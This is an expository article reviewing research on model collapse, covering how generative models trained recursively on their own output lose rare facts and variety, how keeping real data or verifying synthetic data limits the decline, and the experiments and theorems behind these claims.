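Suppose a fact makes up 0.1% of the statements in a corpus, and a model that has learned all the frequencies perfectly generates 1,000 statements. The probability that none of them contains the fact is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A successor model that learns frequencies by counting gives the missing fact a probability of zero. Later models train only on what this model generates, so the fact cannot return. If the fact instead survives the first round, it appears 1.6 times on average, so some rare facts become more common while others disappear. Eventually only one statement is left, and there is a 0.1% chance that it is this fact.

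Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proved that for very general kinds of data, a model trained repeatedly on its own output eventually collapses to a single random point. Even a small, steady supply of real data prevents this collapse, although the model's samples remain noisier than real ones.

How long a fact lasts depends on how often it appeared originally. If it had λ mentions, Suresh and colleagues show that its probability of being gone after k generations is at most

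exp(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

For rare facts in a large corpus, the true probability is close to this limit.

| Mentions in the original data | Gone after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | 14% |

The formula also described well how simple models that predict a word from the few before it lost short word sequences over generations. In this experiment, the models were trained on Wikipedia text and generated a million tokens per generation.

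The tail disappears before average quality suffers because rare items make up little of the text. Suppose a corpus has ten common facts, each making up 9% of the statements, and 100 rare ones at 0.1% each. After one generation of 1,000 statements, about 37 rare facts are gone, a third of all the facts in the corpus, but only 3.7% of the original statements were about them. Accuracy would fall from 100% to about 96% on a test with questions in the same proportions as the corpus.

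Schaeffer and colleagues point out that total collapse, when only one item is left, takes longer with a larger sample. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, they argue, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing that collapse had begun. This is much less reassuring for rarely mentioned facts, because the figures in the table depend on the number of mentions. A fact mentioned once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation whether the corpus contains a thousand statements or a trillion.

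Unlike a model that simply counts, a real language model gives at least a tiny probability to every sequence of tokens. A model whose training data never included the name Margaret Oakes could therefore still name her as the author of *The Ferry at Low Water*, but only by luck, because nothing in the data would favour her over any other name.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. These continuations became the training data for the next generation. They repeated the process up to a ninth generation and ran each experiment five times.

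They measured *perplexity* on real articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p per token, so a perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT-125M's perplexity from 115 to 34. Their paper says that later models, trained without any original data, lost performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with a starting value of 34. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the chart in the 2023 preprint shows perplexity rising and then levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

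The text itself changed more noticeably. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with churches, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. The researchers suspected that repeated phrases might be the cause, so they penalised repetition, but this made the models worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original.

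The experiment is good evidence that this kind of chain damages a small model, but it does not isolate the effect of finite samples. The models generated text by *beam search*, which keeps the most probable continuations it finds instead of sampling at random. This removes unlikely text in every generation, however large the dataset. But the prompts always came from the real articles, which may have kept the models closer to the original than they would have been in a chain with no real text.

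### Faces and digits

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024, first released in 2023), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues trained image models from scratch in every generation. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, named after mad cow disease. The researchers used one type of model for photographs of faces and another for handwritten digits. They measured quality (whether the generated images look real) separately from diversity (how much of the variety in the real images the generated ones cover).

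When each generation of the model was sampled without bias, both quality and diversity fell. Faint cross-hatching on the generated faces grew stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the generated digits were illegible.

Many image models have a setting that trades variety for better-looking pictures, which users often prefer. When the researchers used it, quality was maintained but variety fell faster. The digits stayed readable, but in the end the model produced little more than one version of each.

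A preference for typical outputs can be modeled by multiplying the bell curve's variance by 0.7 before sampling from it. If this happens in every generation, less than 3% of the original variance remains after ten generations (0.7¹⁰). With samples of 100, chance alone would leave about 90%. The preference can therefore do far more damage than chance, and larger samples do not reduce that damage.

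### Copies and missing cores

A loss of variety can also fail to show up in the variance. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained diffusion models on small photographs under replacement, starting with 1,024 to 32,768 real images. They measured how far each generated image was from the most similar image in the training set. With the larger datasets, the early models produced new images, but after several generations the models could only copy their training images. With 1,024 images, the first model was already copying.

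The number of training images stayed the same, but the images formed many tight clusters, so the dataset contained less information. Its overall spread hardly changed. The researchers estimated the training set's *entropy*, a measure of its variety, and found that it had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of their novelty score. Variance correlated much more weakly with the same score. Part of the 0.91 correlation may result from the method, because the entropy estimate and the novelty score are both calculated from distances between neighbouring images.

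A count of rare items can be equally misleading. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained successive models on pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare category. Each model trained on a mixture of new real images and slightly distorted images from its predecessor. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The distortion had pushed other items into the bag category and typical bags away from its centre.

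Their main aim was to predict such losses without running every chain in full. They trained many single generations on data with different numbers of rare items and recorded what each model produced. They then combined these results, round after round, with the exact probabilities of drawing each number of rare items. The forecast was the probability that the core of the rare category would have lost more than half its share after six rounds. For nine of ten types of model on simple two-dimensional data, the forecasts were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, the error was 16.4 points because that model's behaviour changed over the rounds, which cannot be seen in single generations.

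### What counts as collapse?

These results do not all concern the same kind of decline. The eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the research literature are:

1. a catastrophic rise in average error on real data
2. any rise in that error compared with training on real data alone
3. error that grows without limit over the generations
4. variance that shrinks towards zero
5. a change in how much a model gains from more data
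6. whole groups of real data disappearing or blurring together
7. the loss of the tail
8. the appearance of invented data that the real distribution would not produce

Some disputes are only about these definitions. Alemohammad and colleagues ran one experiment that kept the real images, and the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same chart and saw no collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

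The theorem about the bell curve combines two definitions of collapse: the variance goes to zero, and the average distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the tail is lost. This growth also depends on dividing by n − 1 when estimating the variance. Maximum likelihood divides by n instead, and the average squared distance then levels off at 2σ². The curve therefore still collapses under the fourth definition (vanishing variance) but not under the third (unbounded distance).

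Even with n − 1, the average is a poor guide to a typical run, in which the mean converges. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against using averages because a developer trains only one chain of models. It proposes calling a model collapsed if, after enough generations, its parameters are almost certain to be wrong by at least some fixed amount.

| Result | What got worse | Definition |
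|---|---|---|
| Rare facts, Suresh and colleagues | Items with few mentions disappear | Loss of the tail |
| Bell curve, maximum likelihood | Spread goes to zero | Shrinking variance |
| Theorem in *Nature* | Spread goes to zero and average distance grows | Shrinking variance and unlimited error |
| Borkar | Everything converges to one point | Shrinking variance |
| OPT-125M | Perplexity rises, and strange text appears | Any rise in error and invented data |
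| Alemohammad and colleagues | Distance from real images grows | Rising error, with lost diversity |
| Shi and colleagues | Models copy their training images | None of the eight exactly |
| Zhang, Du and Luhan | Typical members of a rare category disappear | Loss of part of a group |

Schaeffer and colleagues do not count the OPT-125M result as a loss of the tail. That seems too generous, because the later models favored text to which the first model gave high probability, as one would expect if rarer text were disappearing. The terminology remains unsettled, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still found no general definition in the field.

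### Lost truths and inherited falsehoods

The rare-fact calculation holds even if every statement in every generation is true. Chance removes true and false statements alike, so a falsehood that appears once in the data also has a 37% chance of disappearing in one generation.

Models also inherit false statements from their training data, a separate process that would occur even with unlimited samples. Suppose each model copies the false statements in its training data and also turns 2% of the true ones into new falsehoods. If no falsehood is corrected, the share of true statements after t generations is 0.98ᵗ. After ten generations 18% of the statements are false, and after 35 more than half are. This is LeCun's formula with generations in place of tokens, and it has the same weakness, since a check that removed some falsehoods would change the result.

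Both processes occurred in the *Nature* experiment. The first model, trained only on real articles, already wrote that an 18th-century church dated from the late 19th century. Later models trained on sentences like that one, while the text also lost much of its original variety.

The way a model generates training data for the next one can make an inherited error much worse. In the example of *The Ferry at Low Water*, the model gives 40% to Joan Pettifer and 35% to Margaret Oakes, the true author. If it samples at random, the two names should appear in the next model's training data in about those proportions. If it always writes its most probable answer, the data will contain only Pettifer's name after a single generation, even though the model gave her a lead of just five points.

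Random loss is also harder to catch. If Oakes drops out of the data and a later model guesses at the author, a fact-checker could reject the guess. But it would have found nothing wrong with the earlier dataset, because every sentence left in it was true.

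## How much real data is needed to prevent collapse?

Under replacement, Margaret Oakes can drop out of the data permanently because developers discard the real text after the first generation. Under *accumulation*, they keep that text and add each model's output to it, so her one mention always stays in the pool. Under *accumulate-subsample*, they also keep everything but train each model on a fixed number of items drawn from the pool.

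Researchers have not found a single percentage of real data that prevents collapse in all of these regimes. The amount needed depends on whether the models' errors average out, and on whether collapse means models get steadily worse or only that they stop improving.

### The accumulation theorem

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the regimes in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) using linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². In each later generation, the newest model produces new answers for the same inputs, again with noise. The first model's average squared error, not counting the noise in the test answers, is

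u = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

With 1,000 examples, 100 inputs and a noise variance of 1, u is about 0.11. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already shown that the error after n generations of replacement is n × u. Under accumulation it is

u × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

The inverse squares come from the share of the pool that each new batch makes up. Suppose the pool holds i batches, and fitting them gives the weights wᵢ. The next batch comes from that model, so fitting it alone would give wᵢ plus a new random error e. It makes up one part in i + 1 of the enlarged pool, so the next model's weights are

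wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ + e/(i + 1)

The errors are independent, so their mean squares add, and squaring 1/(i + 1) gives the terms of the sum. Old errors do not shrink, because every later batch reproduces them. When each new batch replaces the old data, that batch is the whole dataset, so each error counts in full.

| Training data | Error after 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only (replacement) | 10u | 100u | none |
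| Newest model's output only, but i batches in generation i | 2.9u | 5.2u | none |
| All batches so far (accumulation) | 1.55u | 1.63u | 1.645u |
| The same amount of data, all real | about 0.1u | about 0.01u | 0 |

A larger dataset therefore doesn't explain the benefit of accumulation, since error still grows without limit when a growing dataset contains no real examples. With accumulation, the tenth model still has 55% more error than the first, despite having ten times as much data, so a developer would get lower error by discarding all the synthetic batches. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression.

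For accumulate-subsample, Schaeffer and colleagues reported in March 2025 that test loss seemed to stabilise but that nobody had proved it. The same reasoning suggests why the loss might stabilise, at least when the model only estimates an average. Each model is trained on only a sample of the pool, so its squared error in estimating the pool's average is at most u, and its output adds at most another u. A new batch then adds at most 2u/(i + 1)² to the pool's error. Including the last model's own sampling error, the total stays below about 3.3u.

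Rare items can disappear from the models' output even when average error is limited. If a fact is mentioned once in the original data and the models learn frequencies by counting, then under replacement it has an 84% chance of being gone after ten generations. Under accumulation, there is about a 5% chance that none of ten synthetic batches mentions it. In that case the original mention remains, but its share of the pool falls to one eleventh of what it was.

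### Language models on children's stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories with 470 million tokens. They trained each new model from scratch on either the previous model's stories alone or all the stories so far. The table gives the loss, the average −log p per token, on held-out original stories. A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, and 2.91 to about 18.

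| Model | Original stories only | Fourth generation, accumulation | Fourth generation, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

By the tenth generation of replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss had reached 2.91. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely, it reached 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000. With accumulation, the loss was only 1.75 after four generations at that temperature. Growing the synthetic dataset without keeping the original data gave a loss of 2.18 in the fourth generation, between those for replacement and accumulation.

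Loss fell slightly under accumulation, although the theorem predicts a small rise, probably because the models trained for longer, since a bigger pool means more training steps. In another run with a fifth of the stories, adding three synthetic batches lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while training three times on the original stories alone lowered it to 1.99. The lower loss under accumulation is therefore weak evidence that the synthetic stories taught the models anything. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories too, so the experiment measures distance from that collection, not from human writing.

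Accumulation worked less well for an image model trained on faces. Its error kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement, and it stopped generating details such as glasses. It could still reproduce glasses from a photograph that contained them, so it had not lost the ability to represent them.

### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion, also from linear regression. They considered a single training run on a mixture in which a share p of the examples is synthetic. Let c² be the average squared difference between the answers that the true rule and the synthetic source would give, leaving out noise. If the number of examples n is much larger than the number of inputs d,

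error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

The σ²d/n term shrinks as the dataset grows, but p²c² does not. The synthetic examples pull the model a fraction p of the way towards the wrong rule, and squaring that distance gives the factor p². Beyond some point, a larger dataset with the same mixture hardly helps. The researchers call this strong model collapse.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites this work for the claim that even 0.1% of synthetic data can halt progress. The October 2024 version of the paper gives 1% as its example. Any fixed share above zero leaves some permanent error, so neither figure is a threshold, but the error can be tiny. If σ² and c² are both 1 and 10% of the data are synthetic, the permanent error matches the ordinary error at 100 examples per input. With 1% synthetic data, the two match at 10,000 examples per input, and with 0.1%, at a million. Well before the two errors match, adding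 data helps almost as much as it would without the synthetic share.

In experiments with handwritten digits, improvement slowed and eventually stopped as the synthetic share rose. The evidence for language models is weaker. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters learned more slowly from simple stories when some were synthetic, but the researchers predicted a plateau without observing one. When they trained models only on synthetic stories, larger models did better with fewer than 10 billion training tokens and worse with more than 30 billion.

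These results are consistent with the accumulation theorem because the two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep the original real dataset fixed, add generations, and say that a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded, so a permanent error of p²c² does not count. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the synthetic share and its quality fixed while they add data, and they call it collapse when the extra data stop helping. Accumulation does lead to collapse under this second definition, since error rises from u towards 1.645u while the pool grows without limit.

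Dohmatob and colleagues also call data "synthetic" whenever its distribution differs from that of the real data, so human writing full of mistakes would count. Their theorem is a warning about training on data with a consistent error, whether people or models produced it.

### The golden ratio

A developer who can tell real examples from synthetic ones could give the real ones more weight. In the setting Dohmatob and colleagues study, the best weight for the synthetic examples goes to zero as the dataset grows, because a flawed source adds nothing useful once real data are abundant. Synthetic examples can still deserve some weight when real data are scarce and the synthetic data contain information the developer no longer has.

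He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, analysed such a case. In each generation the developer collects n new real examples and generates m synthetic ones from the previous model, then discards both. Privacy rules might require this, for example by limiting how long a company may keep personal data. Let w be the weight on the real examples, k = n/m, and E the long-run squared error in estimating an average, as a multiple of the error from n real examples alone. The new error combines sampling error from the real examples with the previous model's error and the sampling error in its output:

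E = w² + (1 − w)²(E + k)

Solving for E and choosing the w that makes it smallest gives

w = [√(k² + 4k) − k]/2

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight on the real data is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. At that weight, the error is also about 0.618 times the error with the new real data alone, or 38% lower.

| Synthetic examples per real one | Best weight on real data | Error at best weight | Error if every example counts equally |
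|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Weighting matters little when there are as many real examples as synthetic ones, but it reduces the error fivefold when synthetic examples outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. The synthetic data help because each model retains some information from real examples that the developer has since deleted. The error would go to zero over the generations if the developer could keep all the real examples, but it does not with any fixed weight in this scheme.

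The weight on real data, w, can also be too low. The error in estimating the spread of a bell curve grows without limit if w is at or below 1 − √[(m − 1)/(m + 1)], where m is the number of synthetic examples per generation. With 100 synthetic examples, this threshold is about 1%.

Other settings give different requirements. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) studies simple language models that reuse a fixed real dataset. Its theorem guarantees that later models stay close to the first only if there are exponentially fewer synthetic examples than real ones. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, describe the exact minimum ratio as an open question. They derive new guarantees because an earlier bound could become uninformative for distributions over very many items, such as a language model's tokens.

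### When the share of real data goes to zero

Weighting requires labels that separate real from synthetic text, and text from the web usually lacks them. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied training without such labels. Their models fit a bell curve, in one or more dimensions, to all the data accumulated so far. Each new batch mixes fresh real examples with output from the latest model, and the fitting procedure treats both alike.

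Let rₜ be the expected real share of batch t, and qₜ the share of the enlarged pool that this batch makes up. The average squared error goes to zero if and only if

r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + r₃q₃ + … = ∞

Each term is the fraction of the pool that is newly added real data. If all batches have the same size, qₜ is roughly 1/t for large t. Any constant real share is then enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. The real share can even shrink to zero if it does so slowly enough.

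| Real share of batch t | t = 10 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 | Does the error go to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | yes |
| 1/ln(t + 2) | 40% | 14% | 7% | yes |
| 1/√t | 32% | 3% | 0.1% | no |
| 1/t | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | no |

The "vanishing" real share in the 1/ln(t + 2) plan shrinks so slowly that it is still 7% after a million batches. The criterion also can't be used to distinguish good plans from bad ones over a few generations, since the 1/ln(t + 2) and 1/√t plans differ little at first. Failure is also mild here, since the average squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its starting value.

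The speed of improvement matters more in practice. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error in the mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, as it would with real data alone. If a larger share α is synthetic, the error falls only in proportion to 1/N^(2(1 − α)). Halving the error takes 32 times as much data at α = 90%, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%.

Identifying the real examples would therefore be very valuable. If batches that are 90% synthetic are added to a pool until it holds a million examples, about 100,000 of those examples are real. But by Turgeman and Tirer's calculation, the whole pool gives an estimate only about as accurate as 100 real examples would on their own.

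### Errors that do not average out

This theorem seems to conflict with strong model collapse because the two results assume different sources of synthetic data. With 10% synthetic data in every batch, the model's error goes to zero for Turgeman and Tirer but stays above a fixed level for Dohmatob and colleagues. In Turgeman and Tirer's analysis, each new model improves as real data come in, so its output improves too. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a source that stays equally wrong however much data the developer collects.

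A simple extension connects the two. Suppose each model's output is off by an amount b from the average of its training data, always in the same direction. If a share α of every batch is synthetic, the pool's average settles where the pull of the fresh real data balances this bias:

(1 − α) × shift = αb, so shift = αb/(1 − α)

The lasting shift is 0.11b with 10% synthetic data, b with 50%, and 9b with 90%. When the synthetic share α is small, the squared shift is close to α²b², the same form as the permanent error p²c². Random errors are harmless in the long run if enough real data keep arriving, but a consistent bias causes a lasting shift that increases rapidly as the synthetic share rises above half.

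Real models have such biases. Low-temperature sampling favours typical text in every generation, and a model that is too simple misrepresents its data in the same way each time. Turgeman and Tirer trained image models repeatedly on mixtures of real and generated pictures. Every mixture with some fresh real images produced models better than the first, but when the synthetic share was large, improvement eventually stopped. Their theorem does not predict this plateau, but these biases might explain it. They suggest that better training or a larger model might remove it.

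### Models that train on one another

Text on the web comes from many models, so a developer's next model may learn from a competitor's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* represents this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first one's output. Natural data sources and models that no longer change count as stable. In each round, the other models retrain on new output from their sources. The study defines collapse as a model's error becoming much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data.

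Whether a model collapses depends on where its suppliers get their data. In one example from the study, a model trains only on its own output, and a second model trains on the first model's output together with a stable source. Both collapse, so a stable source does not protect a model if another supplier drifts without limit. In the same network, a model that trains only on the output of a model with stable suppliers avoids collapse. Adding a stable source to the first model's training data would prevent both collapses.

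According to the same paper, an earlier analysis of linear regression, *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), found that models trained on one another's outputs can improve but also become more alike. If one model's outputs correctly name the author of *The Ferry at Low Water* and another's correctly name where Oakes studied, each model can learn the missing fact from the other. But if a third model's outputs repeat the claim about Joan Pettifer, the others can learn that mistake too, and polling several models would then be less likely to catch it.

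### Which assumptions fit the web?

Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and then 15 trillion tokens, with human and machine text presumably accumulating together. Accumulation is therefore closer to practice than replacement. Accumulate-subsample may be closer still, since developers also filter their data and have limited computing budgets, but it has the least theory behind it.

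People also keep writing new text, which fits Turgeman and Tirer's model better than one with a fixed real dataset. Developers can partly separate human text from model-generated text, although Turgeman and Tirer assume they cannot. Detectors are unreliable, but text archived before chatbots became popular in late 2022 is almost entirely human. Developers can keep that text and give it extra weight, though it contains nothing about later events.

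The theorems assume that synthetic text is an unbiased sample of what a model has learned, which is their least realistic assumption. Chatbots have undergone training that changes their style and calibration, and users choose which answers to post. The theorems also describe limits over very many generations, whereas OpenAI's GPT series had only five main generations from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-5 in 2025. Over so few generations, the bias in each model's output and the share of synthetic text probably matter more than whether the error would eventually reach zero.

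## Does checking generated data before training on it prevent collapse?

A model that trains on a fair sample of its own answers mostly relearns its own probabilities, plus some sampling noise. Checking the answers first changes those probabilities. The model asked about *The Ferry at Low Water* answers Durham 38% of the time and Leeds 33%. If a developer compares a thousand such answers with a reliable biography of Margaret Oakes and keeps only those the biography supports, the next model trains on about 330 answers that all say Leeds. The new information comes from the biography, through the decision to accept or reject each answer. The generator could not have supplied it, because it gives Durham a higher probability than Leeds.

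A verifier can only select, though. If the model never said Leeds, the biography would reject everything, and nothing would remain to train on.

### How much a filter improves the data

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 540 right and 80 wrong ones pass, so 87% of the kept data are correct. If the verifier shares the generator's blind spots and accepts 80% of the wrong answers, 320 wrong ones pass, and only 63% of the kept data are correct. In terms of odds,

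right : wrong after filtering = right : wrong before × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

The better verifier multiplies the odds by 4.5 and the worse one by 1.125. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often leaves the odds unchanged, however strict it is.

A verifier tends to miss the same mistakes every time, so repeated rounds of checking improve the data less than constant acceptance rates would imply. If the next model were exactly as accurate as its training data, and the better verifier kept the same acceptance rates, a second round would give 97% correct data and a third 99%. But suppose the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers because it cannot distinguish certain kinds of mistake from right answers, and rejects all others. After one round, only the undetectable kinds are left. The verifier accepts them as readily as right answers,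 so the data stay 87% correct however many rounds follow.

### Self-training with an answer key

In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, which uses the answers to existing questions as the verifier. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, describe the loop:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each training question.
2. A program discards every chain whose answer is wrong.
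3. Developers fine-tune the original model on the remaining chains.
4. The new model returns to the first step.

ReST, from 2023, ranks and filters a language model's outputs with a reward model trained on human preferences. A 2024 variant, ReST-EM, adds no human-written data and starts each round of fine-tuning from the base model.

Amin and colleagues reproduced this kind of training with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used 7,000 training problems from GSM8K and 374 from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises whose solutions a program can test. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

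| Training | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Five rounds on all of its own solutions | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Five rounds on its own correct solutions | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus weak outside solutions | 44.6% | 32.8% |

The model got worse without the check, but with it, the model did about as well on GSM8K as it did after a round of training on human-written solutions.

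On the MBPP training problems, the pretrained model solved 22.7% in a single attempt and 69.8% in at least one of 32 attempts. After five rounds of training on filtered data, these figures were 62.6% and 69.0%. The model had become far more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but it could not solve a larger share of them within 32 attempts. On the GSM8K training problems, the share solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 62.6% to 72.8%.

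The method in the last row of the table addresses this limit. After each round, the program passes the unsolved problems to an outside source, which needs to solve only a fixed share β of them. Amin and colleagues prove that the share of unsolved problems then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − β per round. With β at 10%, their bound guarantees 99% accuracy on the training problems after about 74 rounds. The proof assumes a flawless check of the model's own answers and a model that can fit any training data exactly.

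In the experiment, the outside source was another copy of the pretrained Gemma, which made 56,000 attempts per round at the problems the main model had failed. Part of the gain therefore came from making more attempts at hard problems. Accuracy on GSM8K still reached 43.8% when half of the outside solutions were wrong.

### How good does the verifier have to be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived a condition for a problem with two classes, such as sorting photographs into cats and dogs. Let p be the generator's error rate, and let φ and ψ be the shares of right and wrong labels that the verifier accepts. With unlimited data, a new model learns the classes perfectly if

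p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

If p is above this limit, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. The error rate p is below the limit when (1 − p)φ > pψ, that is, when more than half of the kept labels are right. The limits for the two verifiers in the earlier example are 82% and 53%, so a generator with a 40% error rate would be good enough for either.

It would also be good enough without a verifier, since the limit on the error rate is then 50%. As in a majority vote, scattered errors cancel out when most of the labels are right. Gemma started with an error rate far above 50% on both sets of problems, so its decline on unfiltered solutions is consistent with the theorem. But those problems have many possible answers instead of two, so experiments closer to text generation are more informative.

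Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer on 200,000 random matrices to predict their eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its predictions were within 1% of the truth 20% of the time. When it listed 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time. The candidate it ranked as most probable was that accurate only 19% of the time, so the model often produced an accurate answer but failed to pick it out.

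New models trained on the generator's unchecked predictions did worse than the generator, even with 10 million examples. When a program kept only predictions within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers then made the program let some wrong predictions through. The new models matched the generator when about 54% of the wrong predictions passed, though the theorem's limit for a generator this inaccurate is only 25%. One likely reason is that a prediction that is off by 2% is still useful for training, unlike a wrong label in a two-class problem.

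In their other experiment, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. A verifier kept the eighth of the generated summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A model trained on these outperformed the model that generated them and even one trained on all the human-written summaries. The verifier had access to every human summary and selected by the same word-overlap score that the test used, which helps explain the result.

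Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was no better than random choice at selecting among Llama 2's summaries. Llama 2 did improve when trained on its own summaries that it rated most probable. Feng and colleagues attribute this gain to the choice of articles, since Llama 2 could select easy ones from a much larger pool than it had first trained on. The gain is therefore weak evidence that Llama 2 could detect its own errors.

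### Early gains, then the verifier's bias

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, asked where many rounds with an imperfect verifier lead. In their linear regression, the verifier has its own estimate of the correct weights, θ_c, and accepts an example if the answer is close enough to the one θ_c would give. It reveals only whether it accepts. Each new model trains solely on accepted examples from the previous one. If θₖ is the model's estimate after k rounds,

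average of |θₖ − θ_c|² ≤ ρ^(2k) × average of |θ₀ − θ_c|² + sampling noise

Because ρ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero over the rounds. If the number of accepted examples also grows without limit, the noise vanishes too, and the model converges to the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

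For example, suppose the model is estimating a single number whose true value is 0. The verifier's estimate is 1, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's.

| Starting estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1 |

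The model that starts at −2 comes close to the truth in round 2 and then moves away. The model that starts at 3 improves in every round, but its error never falls below 1. The model that starts at 0.3 is already better than the verifier, and checking makes it worse. To stop at the best round, a developer needs real test data, because the verifier's rating of the model keeps rising as the model moves past the truth.

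Even with a perfect verifier, correcting the model takes several rounds of filtering and retraining, because the verifier accepts every answer within some range and the accepted answers are still biased towards the model's old estimate.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on those of its own generated images that a verifier rated most realistic. The verifier had been trained on 60,000 real images. The model's final images scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. So the model gained much of the information in the real images through the verifier, although it trained directly on only 500 of them. When verifiers were trained on fewer real images, the model stopped improving earlier or got worse.

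The evidence that models converge on a biased verifier's estimate comes mainly from the theorem and from simulated regressions. The language experiment provides little evidence about biased verifiers because its verifier compared each summary with a human-written one. In that experiment, a model with 135 million parameters improved at summarizing news for several rounds and then levelled off.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance rose and then fell when a reward model filtered the data and every round used the same amount. Using more data in later rounds usually made progress steadier, though some runs still declined after very long fine-tuning. More data per round reduces sampling noise, but in the bound above, the noise from a constant amount of data levels off, so sampling noise would not explain a continuing decline.

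A strict check can do harm even if the verifier makes no mistakes. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026), the verifier accepts an answer only if it lies within a set distance of the true value. A shorter distance makes the data more accurate but leaves fewer examples, and it over-represents questions that the model already answered well. When the researchers updated only some of the model's parameters, as in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, error first fell and then rose as the check became stricter. Some randomness in generation helped. If answers vary widely around the model's estimate, some land near the true value by chance, and the verifier can select those. With little randomness, the model mostly repeats its earlier answers, right or wrong.

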